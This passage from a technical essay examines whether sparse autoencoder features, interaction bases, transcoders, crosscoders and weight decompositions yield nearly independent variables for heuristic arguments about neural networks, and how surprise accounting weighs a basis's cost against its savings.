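When the correlations were $-0.4$, the same four latents took on a negative amount of the first feature. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features. With fewer than 1.7 active latents, the latents hardly resembled the features.

A case with two features shows why mixing reduces the loss. Let both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and let the SAE use only one latent at a time. Suppose the first latent points at an angle $\varphi$ from feature 1 towards feature 2. Its squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$ when feature 1 is active alone and $1 - \sin 2\varphi$ when both are active. If these two situations each have probability $P$, the average error from them is

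$$P\,(\sin^2\varphi + 1 - \sin 2\varphi).$$

The correct direction, $\varphi = 0$, gives an error of $P$. The minimum error is about $0.38P$, at an angle of 32 degrees, so training leads to the mixture instead of the correct direction.

This calculation also applies to independent features that are each active half the time, and the proof in *Sparse but Wrong* requires only that the two features are sometimes active together. With a limit this tight, mixing can therefore occur without correlation, although the five-feature experiment showed no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. The limit also prevents the two latents from ever being active together, which gives them an on–off correlation of $-0.58$ even though the features are independent.

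Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same problem with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the correct features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88. Selecting the SAE with the lower error would therefore have meant selecting the wrong features. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

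In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the signs of mixing increased sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active per token, and SAEs near that number were also best at detecting labelled concepts. For their co-occurrence study, Li and colleagues used an SAE with an average of 41 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests also indicated that about 200 was best. The SAEs in Clarke and colleagues' co-occurrence study of GPT-2 Small had around 30, though the right number for that model may be different. Some of the correlations that these groups measured may therefore be between mixtures of concepts.

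### Hedging and absorption

A dictionary that is too small can have a similar effect. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together, a problem named in *Feature Hedging* (2025). When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50 features, the latents contained parts of the features left out, even at the best number of active latents.

Feature absorption happens when one feature implies another. *Broken Latents* describes an SAE with four latents trained on four perpendicular features, one of which (the child) was active only when another (the parent) was. The SAE recovered the two unrelated features perfectly, but its latent for the parent was active only when the parent was present without the child. In the Titanic example, the L1 penalty favoured the same arrangement, which removed almost all of the correlation.

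Low correlation between latents is therefore weak evidence that the underlying concepts are independent. Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller clusters in wider SAEs, which they consider reassuring. Wider SAEs may separate concepts better, but they may also absorb general concepts into more specific ones, and co-activation counts cannot distinguish these two effects.

Other work supports the link between correlation and poor recovery. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its training algorithm recovers the true features, but only if they co-occur rarely enough. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each learned feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing one feature usually affected many concepts, even when the concepts in the training data were evenly distributed.

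### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say how much damage correlations do. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 are active at once on average. Each activation is a sum of feature directions, so curved concepts can't explain an SAE's poor performance.

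Most of the features belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees, each with three levels below the root. Each feature above the bottom level has four children, for a total of 10,880 features. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be active at a time. The benchmark also uses 25 shared random factors to add weaker correlations throughout the dictionary.

This structure would suit a heuristic argument if the true features were known. Of the 134 million pairs of features, only 29,184, or about one in 4,600, contain a feature that implies the other through the hierarchy. Another 16,128 pairs are siblings that exclude each other. The weaker correlations affect far more pairs, but 409,600 numbers describe how every feature depends on the 25 factors. There are therefore many correlations, but they have a short description. However, this comes from the benchmark's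 design, and according to its paper, it is not known how strong the correlations or how deep the hierarchies are in real models.

They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. This was fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs trained on language models to have fewer latents than features too. They then tested how well each latent detected its closest feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and lower when there are false alarms or misses. The best design scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Increasing the correlations between features made the SAEs reconstruct the activations better but detect the features slightly worse, which is what we would expect if the SAEs were mixing features.

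### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE does not reproduce activations exactly. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance, so the error can contain almost 15 percent of it. The probabilistic model behind SAEs treats this error as Gaussian noise that is independent of the features and has the same variance in every direction.

The L1 penalty alone contradicts this assumption. Because it reduces each active coefficient by $\lambda/2$, it leaves an error along the feature's direction whenever the feature is active. One could correct this by rescaling, but the error may also contain whole concepts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, considered an activation with two parts: a fixed direction, such as the presence of the word "wait", and random variation spread evenly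 over $m$ other directions. They assumed a perfect dictionary with perpendicular directions, and proved that the share of the random part's squared size that the SAE keeps is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the typical length of the random part. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, this bound is 48 percent for 25 directions, 5 percent for 100 and 0.007 percent for 400. If the fixed part also has length 1, the SAE keeps 64 percent of its squared size. The penalty removes the random part because each of its coefficients is small, although together they are as large as the fixed part.

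This analysis covers an idealised encoder, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. But it shows how the error could include a complex behaviour that always occurs with a feature the SAE keeps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite work by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark that found signs of nonlinear structure in SAE errors.

A heuristic argument could track the covariance matrix of the error, but this matrix has as many distinct entries as the covariance matrix of the neurons. Tracking all of it would cancel any saving from the features at order two and would still not capture how the error depends on the features.

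The error may matter little on average. When Koromilas and colleagues replaced activations with the reconstructions of ordinary SAEs, the language models kept 97 to 99 percent of their predictive performance. But that result is for ordinary text, and the lost 1 to 3 percent could be important for estimating the probability of a rare failure.

### Different runs find different features

The dictionary also depends on the training run. A paper by Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), reports in its title that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data learn different features. In the 50-feature experiment, the result also depended on how many latents were active at the start of training. SAEs that started with too many still found the right features once the number came down to 11, but SAEs that started with too few never fully recovered.

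Bhalla and colleagues argue that some of this variation is harmless. If colours lie on a circle, for example, evenly spaced features can cover it starting at any angle. When all hues are equally common, every starting angle gives the same loss, so two runs can produce different sets of features, with the correlations within one set exactly matching those within the other.

A heuristic argument can use any dictionary in which the important dependence has a short description, so the dictionary need not be unique. Instability still causes practical difficulties because a list of correlations found for one dictionary cannot simply be reused for another. This would be a particular problem for ARC's plan to keep updating an estimator's advice while the network trains.

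### Can better designs solve the problem?

The simplest response is to use a larger dictionary. This should reduce hedging, and it also reduced co-occurrence in experiments by Clarke and colleagues. But doubling the number of features quadruples the number of pairs, so the list of correlations grows unless the fraction of pairs it includes falls by at least a factor of four. Larger dictionaries also do not prevent absorption.

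Allowing more active features may prevent some of the mixing, but it also creates more combinations to consider. A token with 41 active features has 820 active pairs, while a token with 200 has 19,900.

Matryoshka SAEs address hierarchies. During training, the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set has to, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. This design had the best F1 score in SynthSAEBench but reconstructed activations poorly. The evidence from language models is less favourable. Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a single feature identifies a labelled category, and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest, or tied for lowest, among three designs in all four models. Bhalla and colleagues also included Matryoshka SAEs in their tests on curved concepts.

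More powerful encoders can learn worse latents. Matching pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, each based on what the earlier ones left unexplained. In SynthSAEBench, they had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. As more features overlapped, their reconstruction improved while their latents got worse.

PolySAE improved the average F1 score for labelled categories by about 8 percent, with a similar reconstruction error. Its product terms could remove the need for a separate Starbucks feature, but they make statistics harder to propagate. The variance of an ordinary reconstruction depends only on the variances and covariances of the coefficients. If the reconstruction contains $z_iz_j$, its variance also depends on $\mathbb E[z_i^2z_j^2]$, so even a second-order estimator needs fourth-order information about the features.

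The most promising approach for a heuristic argument may be to treat related features as a group and store their joint distribution. The days of the week would be a single variable with eight values, one for each day and one for no day, and seven probabilities would describe it. Bhalla and colleagues used Ising couplings to find groups automatically and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they call the method unreliable, because many features respond to more than one part of a concept. Grouping would also help only if different groups were close to independent, which none of these experiments tested.

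## Do features that are sparse in one layer stay simple in the next?

Even if a layer's features were almost independent, a heuristic argument would still have to calculate the next layer's statistics from them. The next layer can combine independent features into dependent ones, so the features have to suit the network's computation as well as its activations.

### One step in feature coordinates

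Suppose we have one dictionary for the input of an MLP block and another for its output, and let $z$ be the coefficients of the input features. To get the output coefficients $z'$, we decode $z$ into an activation vector, multiply by the first weight matrix, apply the activation function to each neuron, multiply by the second weight matrix and encode the result:

$$z' = e'\big(W_2\,\phi(W_1Dz + c) + b_2\big).$$

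Here $D$ contains the input feature directions, $e'$ is the encoder of the output dictionary, and $c$ and $b_2$ are constants. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studies this map from features to features.

Even if the input features are independent, most pairs of pre-activations $p = W_1Dz + c$ will be correlated, but all these covariances follow from one variance per feature. New relations arise afterwards, because the activation function combines features that reach the same neuron, and several output features may then depend on that neuron. A TopK encoder adds a further dependence, because only a fixed number of output features can be active at once, so one can displace another.

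### Two features and one neuron

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent features that are either 0 or 1, and let them feed a neuron with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$. Only four inputs are possible, so we can write the neuron's output exactly as

$$\phi(w_1z_1+w_2z_2+b) = \alpha_0+\alpha_1z_1+\alpha_2z_2+\alpha_{12}z_1z_2,$$

$$\alpha_{12} = \phi(w_1+w_2+b)-\phi(w_1+b)-\phi(w_2+b)+\phi(b).$$

The interaction $\alpha_{12}$ is zero if the activation function is linear over the four inputs. ReLU meets this condition when both weights are positive and the bias is zero. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$, the interaction is $-1$ and the output is $a = z_1 - z_1z_2$, which is 1 when the first feature is active without the second.

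Suppose each feature is active 10 percent of the time. The neuron then has a correlation of 0.94 with $z_1$ and $-0.10$ with $z_2$, and the third-order cumulant of the three variables, each scaled to variance 1, is $-0.31$. This step introduces two covariances and a third-order term where there were no cross-cumulants before.

The neuron's average output is 0.09. An estimator that keeps only means and variances treats the pre-activation as Gaussian with variance 0.18 and returns 0.17. An estimator that keeps each feature's full distribution returns the exact answer.

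A new dictionary can give a sparser representation of the next layer. Suppose the residual stream carries $z_1$ and $z_2$ forward, so the next activation vector is $(z_1, z_2, a)$. Its nonzero values are $(1,0,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. A dictionary with one feature per axis reconstructs all three exactly, with coefficients that sum to 0.29 on average. A dictionary with one feature for each of the three vectors reduces this average to 0.23. This is the lowest possible average for exact reconstruction with unit-length directions, because a vector's coefficients always add up to at least its length.

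So in this example the L1 penalty favours the second dictionary, whose features are sparser but have more connections between the layers. Each of these features depends on both $z_1$ and $z_2$, which makes six connections, while the first dictionary has four.

The same problem can arise when a later layer uses a single continuous quantity. If a neuron reads temperature from one direction, but the SAE represents temperature with ten features for different ranges, the neuron needs ten connections instead of one. Sparse features may describe the data well without being the variables that the next layer uses.

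### Choosing axes by their effects

The Interaction Basis is a set of axes chosen partly by how later layers use them. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct it from two matrices:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J].$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to $x$. $G$ describes how the activations vary, and $M$ describes how strongly each direction affects the output.

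The method first whitens the activations using $G$, then rotates them to the eigenvectors of $M$ in the whitened coordinates. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so both matrices end up diagonal. The method then scales each axis by the square root of its eigenvalue and drops directions that have almost no variance or almost no effect.

Independent component analysis uses higher cumulants to choose the rotation, whereas the Interaction Basis uses derivatives. In the earlier example, the coordinates $u$ and $v$ were mixtures of two sparse sources. If the rest of the network depends only on $u+v$, the leading eigenvector of $M$ is the direction of the first source, and the method drops the other direction. If the network depends equally strongly on both sources, $M$ is a multiple of the identity, so the method cannot distinguish the sources from their mixtures.

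The derivation relies on two presumptions of independence, namely that one can average over activations and derivatives separately and that different layers are roughly independent. Bushnaq and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues for both and call them strong assumptions.

For a network without activation functions, a local version of the basis provably makes the interactions diagonal, so each coordinate affects at most one coordinate in the next layer. An estimator could then carry each variance forward separately. There is no such guarantee for nonlinear networks.

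They also identify a case in which ReLU does not require us to use individual neurons as the basis. If a group of neurons is always on or off together, then $\phi(p) = r\,p$ for the whole group, where $r$ is 0 or 1. For any matrix $C$, $C\phi(p) = r\,Cp$, so we can change the axes within the group without complicating the nonlinear step, provided we track $r$. They do not expect exact synchronisation to be common in real models.

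### Tests of the Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the local version, which uses derivatives of the next layer's coordinates instead of derivatives of the final output. This version starts at the last layer and works backwards. To measure how sparse the interactions were, the researchers removed connections between adjacent layers, weakest first, until the network's performance fell below a chosen threshold. They compared the results with those for principal components.

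On five small image classifiers, the new axes always needed fewer connections. Keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although the original classifiers were right less than half the time. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread that distinction over several directions.

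The results were less consistent for five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. The new axes needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five, but across the MLP layer in only three.

The method did not achieve its goal on language models. In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. The new axes had a slight advantage, but the results were noisy. Between two layers with 768 coordinates each, 29,000 to 118,000 connections would still remain. The new axes were no easier to interpret than principal components.

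They suspect the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions. An interaction basis has at most one axis per dimension, so it could not separate those features.

### Training features to have few connections

Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) allow more features than dimensions. Farnik and colleagues train two TopK autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, with the loss

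$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial z_j}\right|.$$

The last term penalises the effect of each input feature on each output feature. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only $k$ features are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries (1,024 when $k = 32$) can be nonzero, which makes the method practical. On a small model, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

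The experiments used three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary sparse autoencoders and reconstructed activations only slightly less accurately. Their features scored about the same on automated tests of interpretability. Setting the Jacobian penalty too high damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. The Jacobians were much sparser for trained language models than for the same models with random weights, so at least some of this sparsity comes from what the models learned.

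A derivative describes only small changes, but larger changes usually followed the same slope. In a sample of 10,000 relations between one input feature and one output feature, with the other features held fixed, 88 percent were linear. Another 10 percent were zero up to a threshold and linear above it. When the researchers subtracted 1 from an input feature, whose median value was 2.5, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly in 97.7 percent of cases.

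This is encouraging for covariance propagation, which is exact for linear maps. But the test changed one feature at a time, and a product such as $z_1z_2$ is also linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The relations could therefore all look linear in this test and still produce the third-order cumulants from the two-feature example.

A covariance calculation also needs the slopes to be similar from token to token. For a typical pair of features, the size of the slope varied by roughly 20 to 30 percent of its average, but such a pair was active together only two to six times in the sample. JSAEs cover only one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues have not extended them to the gated MLPs that most recent language models use.

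### Counting connections fairly

Autoencoders trained separately on each layer can create connections that are not in the network. If one dictionary has a single feature for plural nouns and the next has five, one relation appears as five connections. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure this. They remove connections between two layers' features, starting with the weakest, and measure how much the language model's predictions change. The absolute score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

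On a four-layer language model with 216,000 parameters, JSAEs improved the total score by 8.5 percent over ordinary TopK autoencoders. Scores improved in the two middle layers but got worse in the first and last. A badly chosen penalty probably caused the poor result in the first layer.

Fillingham and colleagues also proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary includes the features of all earlier layers plus some new ones. In their toy model, 55 to 75 percent of the active features at any layer came from earlier layers. This would be useful for an estimator because when the residual stream carries features forward unchanged, their covariances with one another stay the same, and only those involving new or altered features need to be recalculated.

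Across whole transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 63 percent but worsened the absolute score by 29 percent. The scores move in opposite directions because Staircase SAEs use larger dictionaries. In the last block, these allow 20 times as many connections as ordinary dictionaries, so an absolute score 2.3 times as high becomes a relative score 89 percent lower. The absolute score is the better guide here because the length of a heuristic argument depends on the number of connections it lists, not their share of all possible connections. On GPT-2 Small, the relative score improved by 39 percent.

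### Transcoders and co-activation

Transcoders avoid converting between features and neurons by replacing the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed them in 2024. A transcoder is a much wider MLP with a sparse hidden layer, trained to produce the same output as the original:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_ex+b_e)+b_d.$$

Each hidden unit is a feature, and the activation function acts on each feature separately, so an estimator can use the same coordinates for its features and for the nonlinear step. But it estimates the behaviour of a replacement network and has to account for the replacement's errors separately.

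Transcoders also give a simple formula for connections through the residual stream. If feature $i$ writes along the direction $d_i$ and a later feature $j$ reads along $w_j$, the direct connection from $i$ to $j$ has weight $V_{ij} = w_j\cdot d_i$. But two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in absolute value, so almost every pair of features has some connection. Many of these connections are interference with no effect in practice, because the two features are never active together.

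Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing uses co-activation to reduce this interference. One of its measures multiplies each weight by an average over real text:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_ia_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Suppose that $V_{ij} = 2$ and that each feature has strength 1 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 elsewhere. The adjusted weight is 2 if they are always active together, 0.02 if they are independent and 0 if they are never active together.

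The quantity $\mathbb{E}[a_ia_j]$ is a second moment, equal to the covariance plus the product of the means. The method measures second-order statistics of learned features and uses them to decide which connections matter. A heuristic argument could use the same scores to choose which pairs to track. Co-activation alone would be a poor criterion for choosing pairs, as PolySAE's learned interactions showed.

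However, the adjusted weight misses inhibition. If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection is real. It also misses relations that exist only among three or more features.

Circuits built from features can be large even for a single prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs with 425,984 features across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons. On each example, between 10,700 and 31,100 features receive a nonzero attribution score, meaning that they may affect how the model's output differs between an original prompt and an altered one. If these features are spread evenly over the layers, there are between 4 million and 36 million possible connections between adjacent layers in total. Many of the scores may be negligible, so this is only the starting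 set for a search. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, also from 2026, suggest that switching from neurons to SAE features does not necessarily shrink this set.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Several of the researchers behind the interaction bases later worked on parameter decomposition, which looks for structure in the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, in one version as

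$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_cv_c^\top.$$

Each part computes one number, $v_c\cdot x$, and multiplies the direction $u_c$ by it. Training requires the parts to sum to the original weights and the network to need only a few of them for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, the 2025 version, uses a second model to predict which parts the network needs for each input. Training then weakens the others by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

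This is close to what Wu and colleagues want for trained networks, since the structured part of the weights in the earlier example, $ab^\top$, has the same form. But the parts needed vary by input, so an estimator that drops the rest would have to track the choice of parts as a separate variable, as with the router in a mixture-of-experts model. The activation function also continues to act on neurons.

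The first tests used toy models for which the researchers already knew the right answer. On a language model, the main encouraging sign is that fewer MLP components than neurons were active, a result Linsefors cites. That result does not measure how strongly the components depend on one another.

### A function computed twice

All the propagation methods described so far summarise one layer, use the summary to calculate the next layer's statistics, and then discard the original calculation. ARC's network takes a string $x$ of $n$ random bits, computes $y = h(x)$ in one layer, and checks it in the next. Here $h$ is a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute but has values that look like coin flips. The network always returns 1, but these methods give 0.5 because they discard the calculation that produced $y$.

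Tracking more cumulants barely helps. Write the bits and the values of $h$ as $+1$ or $-1$. For each set $S$ of input bits, the relation between $y$ and the product of those bits is

$$\hat h(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[y\prod_{i\in S}x_i\Big].$$

This equals the joint cumulant of $y$ and the bits in $S$, because the bits are independent with mean zero. There are $2^n$ such numbers, and their squares add up to 1. For a random-looking function, they all have size roughly $2^{-n/2}$.

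With 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 numbers of size about 0.001. An estimator that tracks how $y$ relates to every set of up to four bits includes 6,196 of these numbers, which account for about 0.6 percent of the total squared size. Its estimate of the probability that the two values agree rises only from 0.5 to about 0.503. Rotating the coordinates does not solve this, because a rotation never moves squared size from a high order to a low one.

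Yet the answer depends on one covariance. If $h'$ is the value that the second layer computes, the probability of agreement is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb{E}[yh']\big),$$

and since $y$ and $h'$ are always equal, $\mathbb{E}[yh'] = 1$. But telling the estimator to track this pair is not enough. It would calculate the covariance from its model of the first layer, in which $y$ has no relation to $x$, and get 0. It needs to know that both layers compute the same function.

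One could detect the failure by running the network on samples and comparing each layer with the prediction made from the previous layer. Here the output is always 1, but the model assigns this a probability of one half, so the KL divergence is one bit. The comparison shows where a relation is missing but does not explain it.

### Features shared between layers

ARC's proposed remedy is a joint model of the activations in all layers, in which $h(x)$ could be a single hidden variable that affects both the first layer's output and the second layer's calculation. Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, are the closest existing tool. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one set of coefficients:

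$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell x^\ell+b_e\Big), \qquad \hat x^\ell = D^\ell e+b_d^\ell.$$

A standard version minimises

$$\sum_\ell\lVert x^\ell-\hat x^\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j e_j\sum_\ell\lVert D^\ell_j\rVert,$$

where $D_j^\ell$ is the direction of feature $j$ in layer $\ell$.

If the crosscoder includes the activations that contain $y$ and $h'$, it can represent both with one feature. Sharing helps because the dictionary has a limited size, and a shared feature leaves room for another one. It does not reduce the penalty, because a shared feature with strength 1 that writes a vector of length 1 in each of two layers adds $2\lambda$, the same total as two separate features that add $\lambda$ each.

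Fillingham and colleagues chose not to use crosscoders because they make it harder to see what each layer represents. With separate autoencoders, any interaction between two layers' features has to pass through the part of the network between those layers. A crosscoder can read the second layer to reconstruct it, so a good reconstruction does not show how the first layer produced the second. Restricting the encoder to earlier layers makes the method more like a transcoder.

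A crosscoder also learns from samples. In the example, it would learn that $y$ and $h'$ agreed on every sampled input, but a deductive estimator should not extend that inductive evidence to other inputs. The shared feature is still useful for deciding where to look in the weights. If both layers contain the same circuit for $h$, comparing the two circuits gives a short argument that the values always agree, but if the layers compute $h$ in different ways, there may be no short argument.

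## When is a better basis worth what it costs?

A rotation or a dictionary can shorten the list of correlations in a heuristic argument, but the argument then has to include the rotation or dictionary itself. The new basis is worth using if it removes more from the argument than it adds, so we need to measure both in the same unit.

### Surprise accounting

ARC proposed such a unit in 2024. Surprise accounting measures an explanation in bits:

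$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation counts its free parameters, the details that "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is $-\log_2$ of the probability the explanation assigns to the behaviour, so an event with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit. On random inputs an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise falls to $256\log_2(4/3) = 106.25$ bits. Adding the 1 bit of explanation gives a total of 107.25 bits.

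The circuit has two halves that use the same inputs. The pattern of NOT gates makes each signal in one half negatively correlated with its counterpart in the other. The correlation is $-1$ at the inputs and halves at each layer, reaching $-0.125$ at the final gate, where it raises the probability of outputting TRUE to 0.78125. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. But every AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other. With both patterns, the correlation stays at $-1$ at every layer, so the final gate always combines a value with its negation. Describing the second pattern takes 7 bits and removes the remaining 91, for a total of 23.

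A change of basis can save little by itself but make a much better explanation possible, as the pattern of NOT gates does. Features that are closer to independent leave fewer correlations to list. Whether the saving is direct or indirect, learning the features is worthwhile if it exceeds the surprise of their own parameters.

ARC notes that the total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models that adds $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per parameter when there are $N$ data points. In the layer of 10,000 neurons where every pair has covariance 0.01, each parameter needs 6.6 bits if we observe 10,000 activations. If the activations are Gaussian, using the true covariance matrix instead of assuming independence saves 69 bits per activation, or about 690,000 bits altogether. Listing the 50 million covariances separately would take 332 million bits, far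 more than it saves. Describing the same matrix with one direction and two variances takes only 66,000 bits, about a tenth of the saving.

### Three ways to measure the cost

There are at least three ways to measure the surprise of an argument, and they treat a change of basis differently.

Description length is the amount of information needed to write the argument down. For sparse covariance propagation, the simplest measure of it is the number of tracked pairs. In a layer of 768 neurons, specifying one of the 294,528 possible pairs takes about 18 bits. The argument doesn't have to include the covariance, because the estimator computes it. A learned rotation takes more bits to describe, because the argument has to include each of its numbers to some precision.

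Information gain measures how far the argument moves the estimator from its default. If $q$ is the default distribution, in which everything is independent, and $p_\pi$ is the distribution after the argument $\pi$, then

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log_2\frac{p_\pi(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

where the average is over real activations. For two Gaussian neurons with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, tracking the covariance gains 1.2 bits. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, they are uncorrelated, the default is already right, and the gain is zero. Both arguments end with exactly the same distribution. Information gain therefore makes a good rotation look free unless we add a separate charge for choosing it.

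An estimator's compute is the number of operations it needs. Each tracked covariance adds terms to the estimator's sums, so tracking more of them always takes more operations. This count includes the operations the estimator does by default, so we can use it to compare estimators that start from different presumptions.

All three measures have problems. Description length and information gain agree for ARC's circuit, but attempts to derive a general relation between them have failed, so it is unclear whether information gain is a reasonable measure of surprise. Description length depends on where the estimator ends and the argument begins. A list of all 294,528 pairs is long, but an estimator with a built-in option to track every covariance needs only one bit to turn it on. An estimator that computes the principal axes itself doesn't need them in the argument, though finding them takes on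 the order of $n^3$ operations. Counting operations avoids this ambiguity but doesn't account for how many other bases someone tried first.

The surprise given the explanation is also hard to define for a real network. In the circuit, we can add it up over all 256 inputs. A network with continuous inputs has infinitely many, so we have to decide how many samples to include. And if an estimator returns a single number without probabilities, we can't calculate how surprising any other value would be.

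### Counting parameters in 768 dimensions

Even a plain count of numbers is informative. The table compares two changes of basis with the statistics they might replace.

| Object | Distinct numbers |
|---|---|
| Covariances between different neurons | 294,528 |
| Free parameters of a rotation | 294,528 |
| Directions of a 24,576-feature dictionary | 18.9 million |
| Third-order cumulants of the neurons | 75.8 million |
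| Fourth-order cumulants of the neurons | 14.6 billion |

A rotation in $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, one for each pair of axes. Using the principal axes removes the same number of covariances. For one layer and order two, the rotation therefore only moves information from the covariance matrix into the axes, and the total number of parameters stays the same. The total falls when the matrix has a simpler structure than a general covariance matrix, as in the layer of 10,000 neurons, where one direction was enough.

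At order three, the same rotation could save much more. If the activations are a rotation of 768 independent sources, using the source axes removes all 75.8 million third-order cross-cumulants. This saving depends on the data, since no rotation can remove all the cross-cumulants from a general table. The principal axes usually won't remove them all either. When the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix all differ, removing the covariances fixes every axis up to its sign, which leaves no freedom to simplify the higher orders.

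Whitening restores that freedom. It has 295,296 parameters, and independent component analysis then adds a rotation with another 294,528. Together they have $768^2 = 589{,}824$ parameters, as many as a general linear change of coordinates.

The dictionary has 64 times as many numbers as the covariance matrix, so it can't save any numbers at order two in a single layer. At order three it could save up to 57 million if the features were independent. If they are not, we also have to list the nonzero cumulants between different features. The 24,576 features have about 2.5 trillion distinct third-order cumulants, and listing more than about one in 43,000 of them would eliminate the saving.

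### Using a basis more than once

An argument needs fewer numbers if several of its parts share a basis. For example, every order can use the same dictionary of independent features, so we count the dictionary's 18.9 million numbers only once.

Sharing a basis across layers is less reliable. A single rotation for 24 layers of a residual stream would have 294,528 parameters, while the layers have 7.1 million covariances. But one rotation can remove all of these covariances only if the layers share their principal axes, and Ashkboos and colleagues found that activations at different transformer blocks were not aligned. A shared dictionary would be as large as the covariance tables of 64 layers combined, although a single layer's third-order table would be enough to match its size.

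One could also use the same basis to answer several questions about a network. Suppose each question requires a different list of a million third-order cumulants in neuron coordinates, but only 50,000 in feature coordinates. Each answer saves 950,000 numbers, so after 20 questions the total saving exceeds the number of entries in the dictionary. Computation may fall by less, or even increase. Carrying every feature covariance through a layer by direct matrix multiplication would take about 33,000 times as many operations as with 768 neurons, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons and the work grows with the cube of the width.

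### Choosing a basis for its answer

Someone who can choose the basis freely can also use it to change the estimate. Take the two uncorrelated neurons with variances 1.9 and 0.1 from earlier, and suppose the network fails when the first neuron exceeds 4. If both neurons are Gaussian with mean 0, the probability of failure is 0.19 percent. An estimator that tracks only variances gets this right in neuron coordinates. If we rotate the axes by an angle $\theta$, it estimates the first neuron's variance as

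$$1 + 0.9\cos^2 2\theta.$$

We can therefore get any variance between 1 and 1.9 by choosing the angle. At 45 degrees, the estimated probability of failure is 0.003 percent, about 60 times too low.

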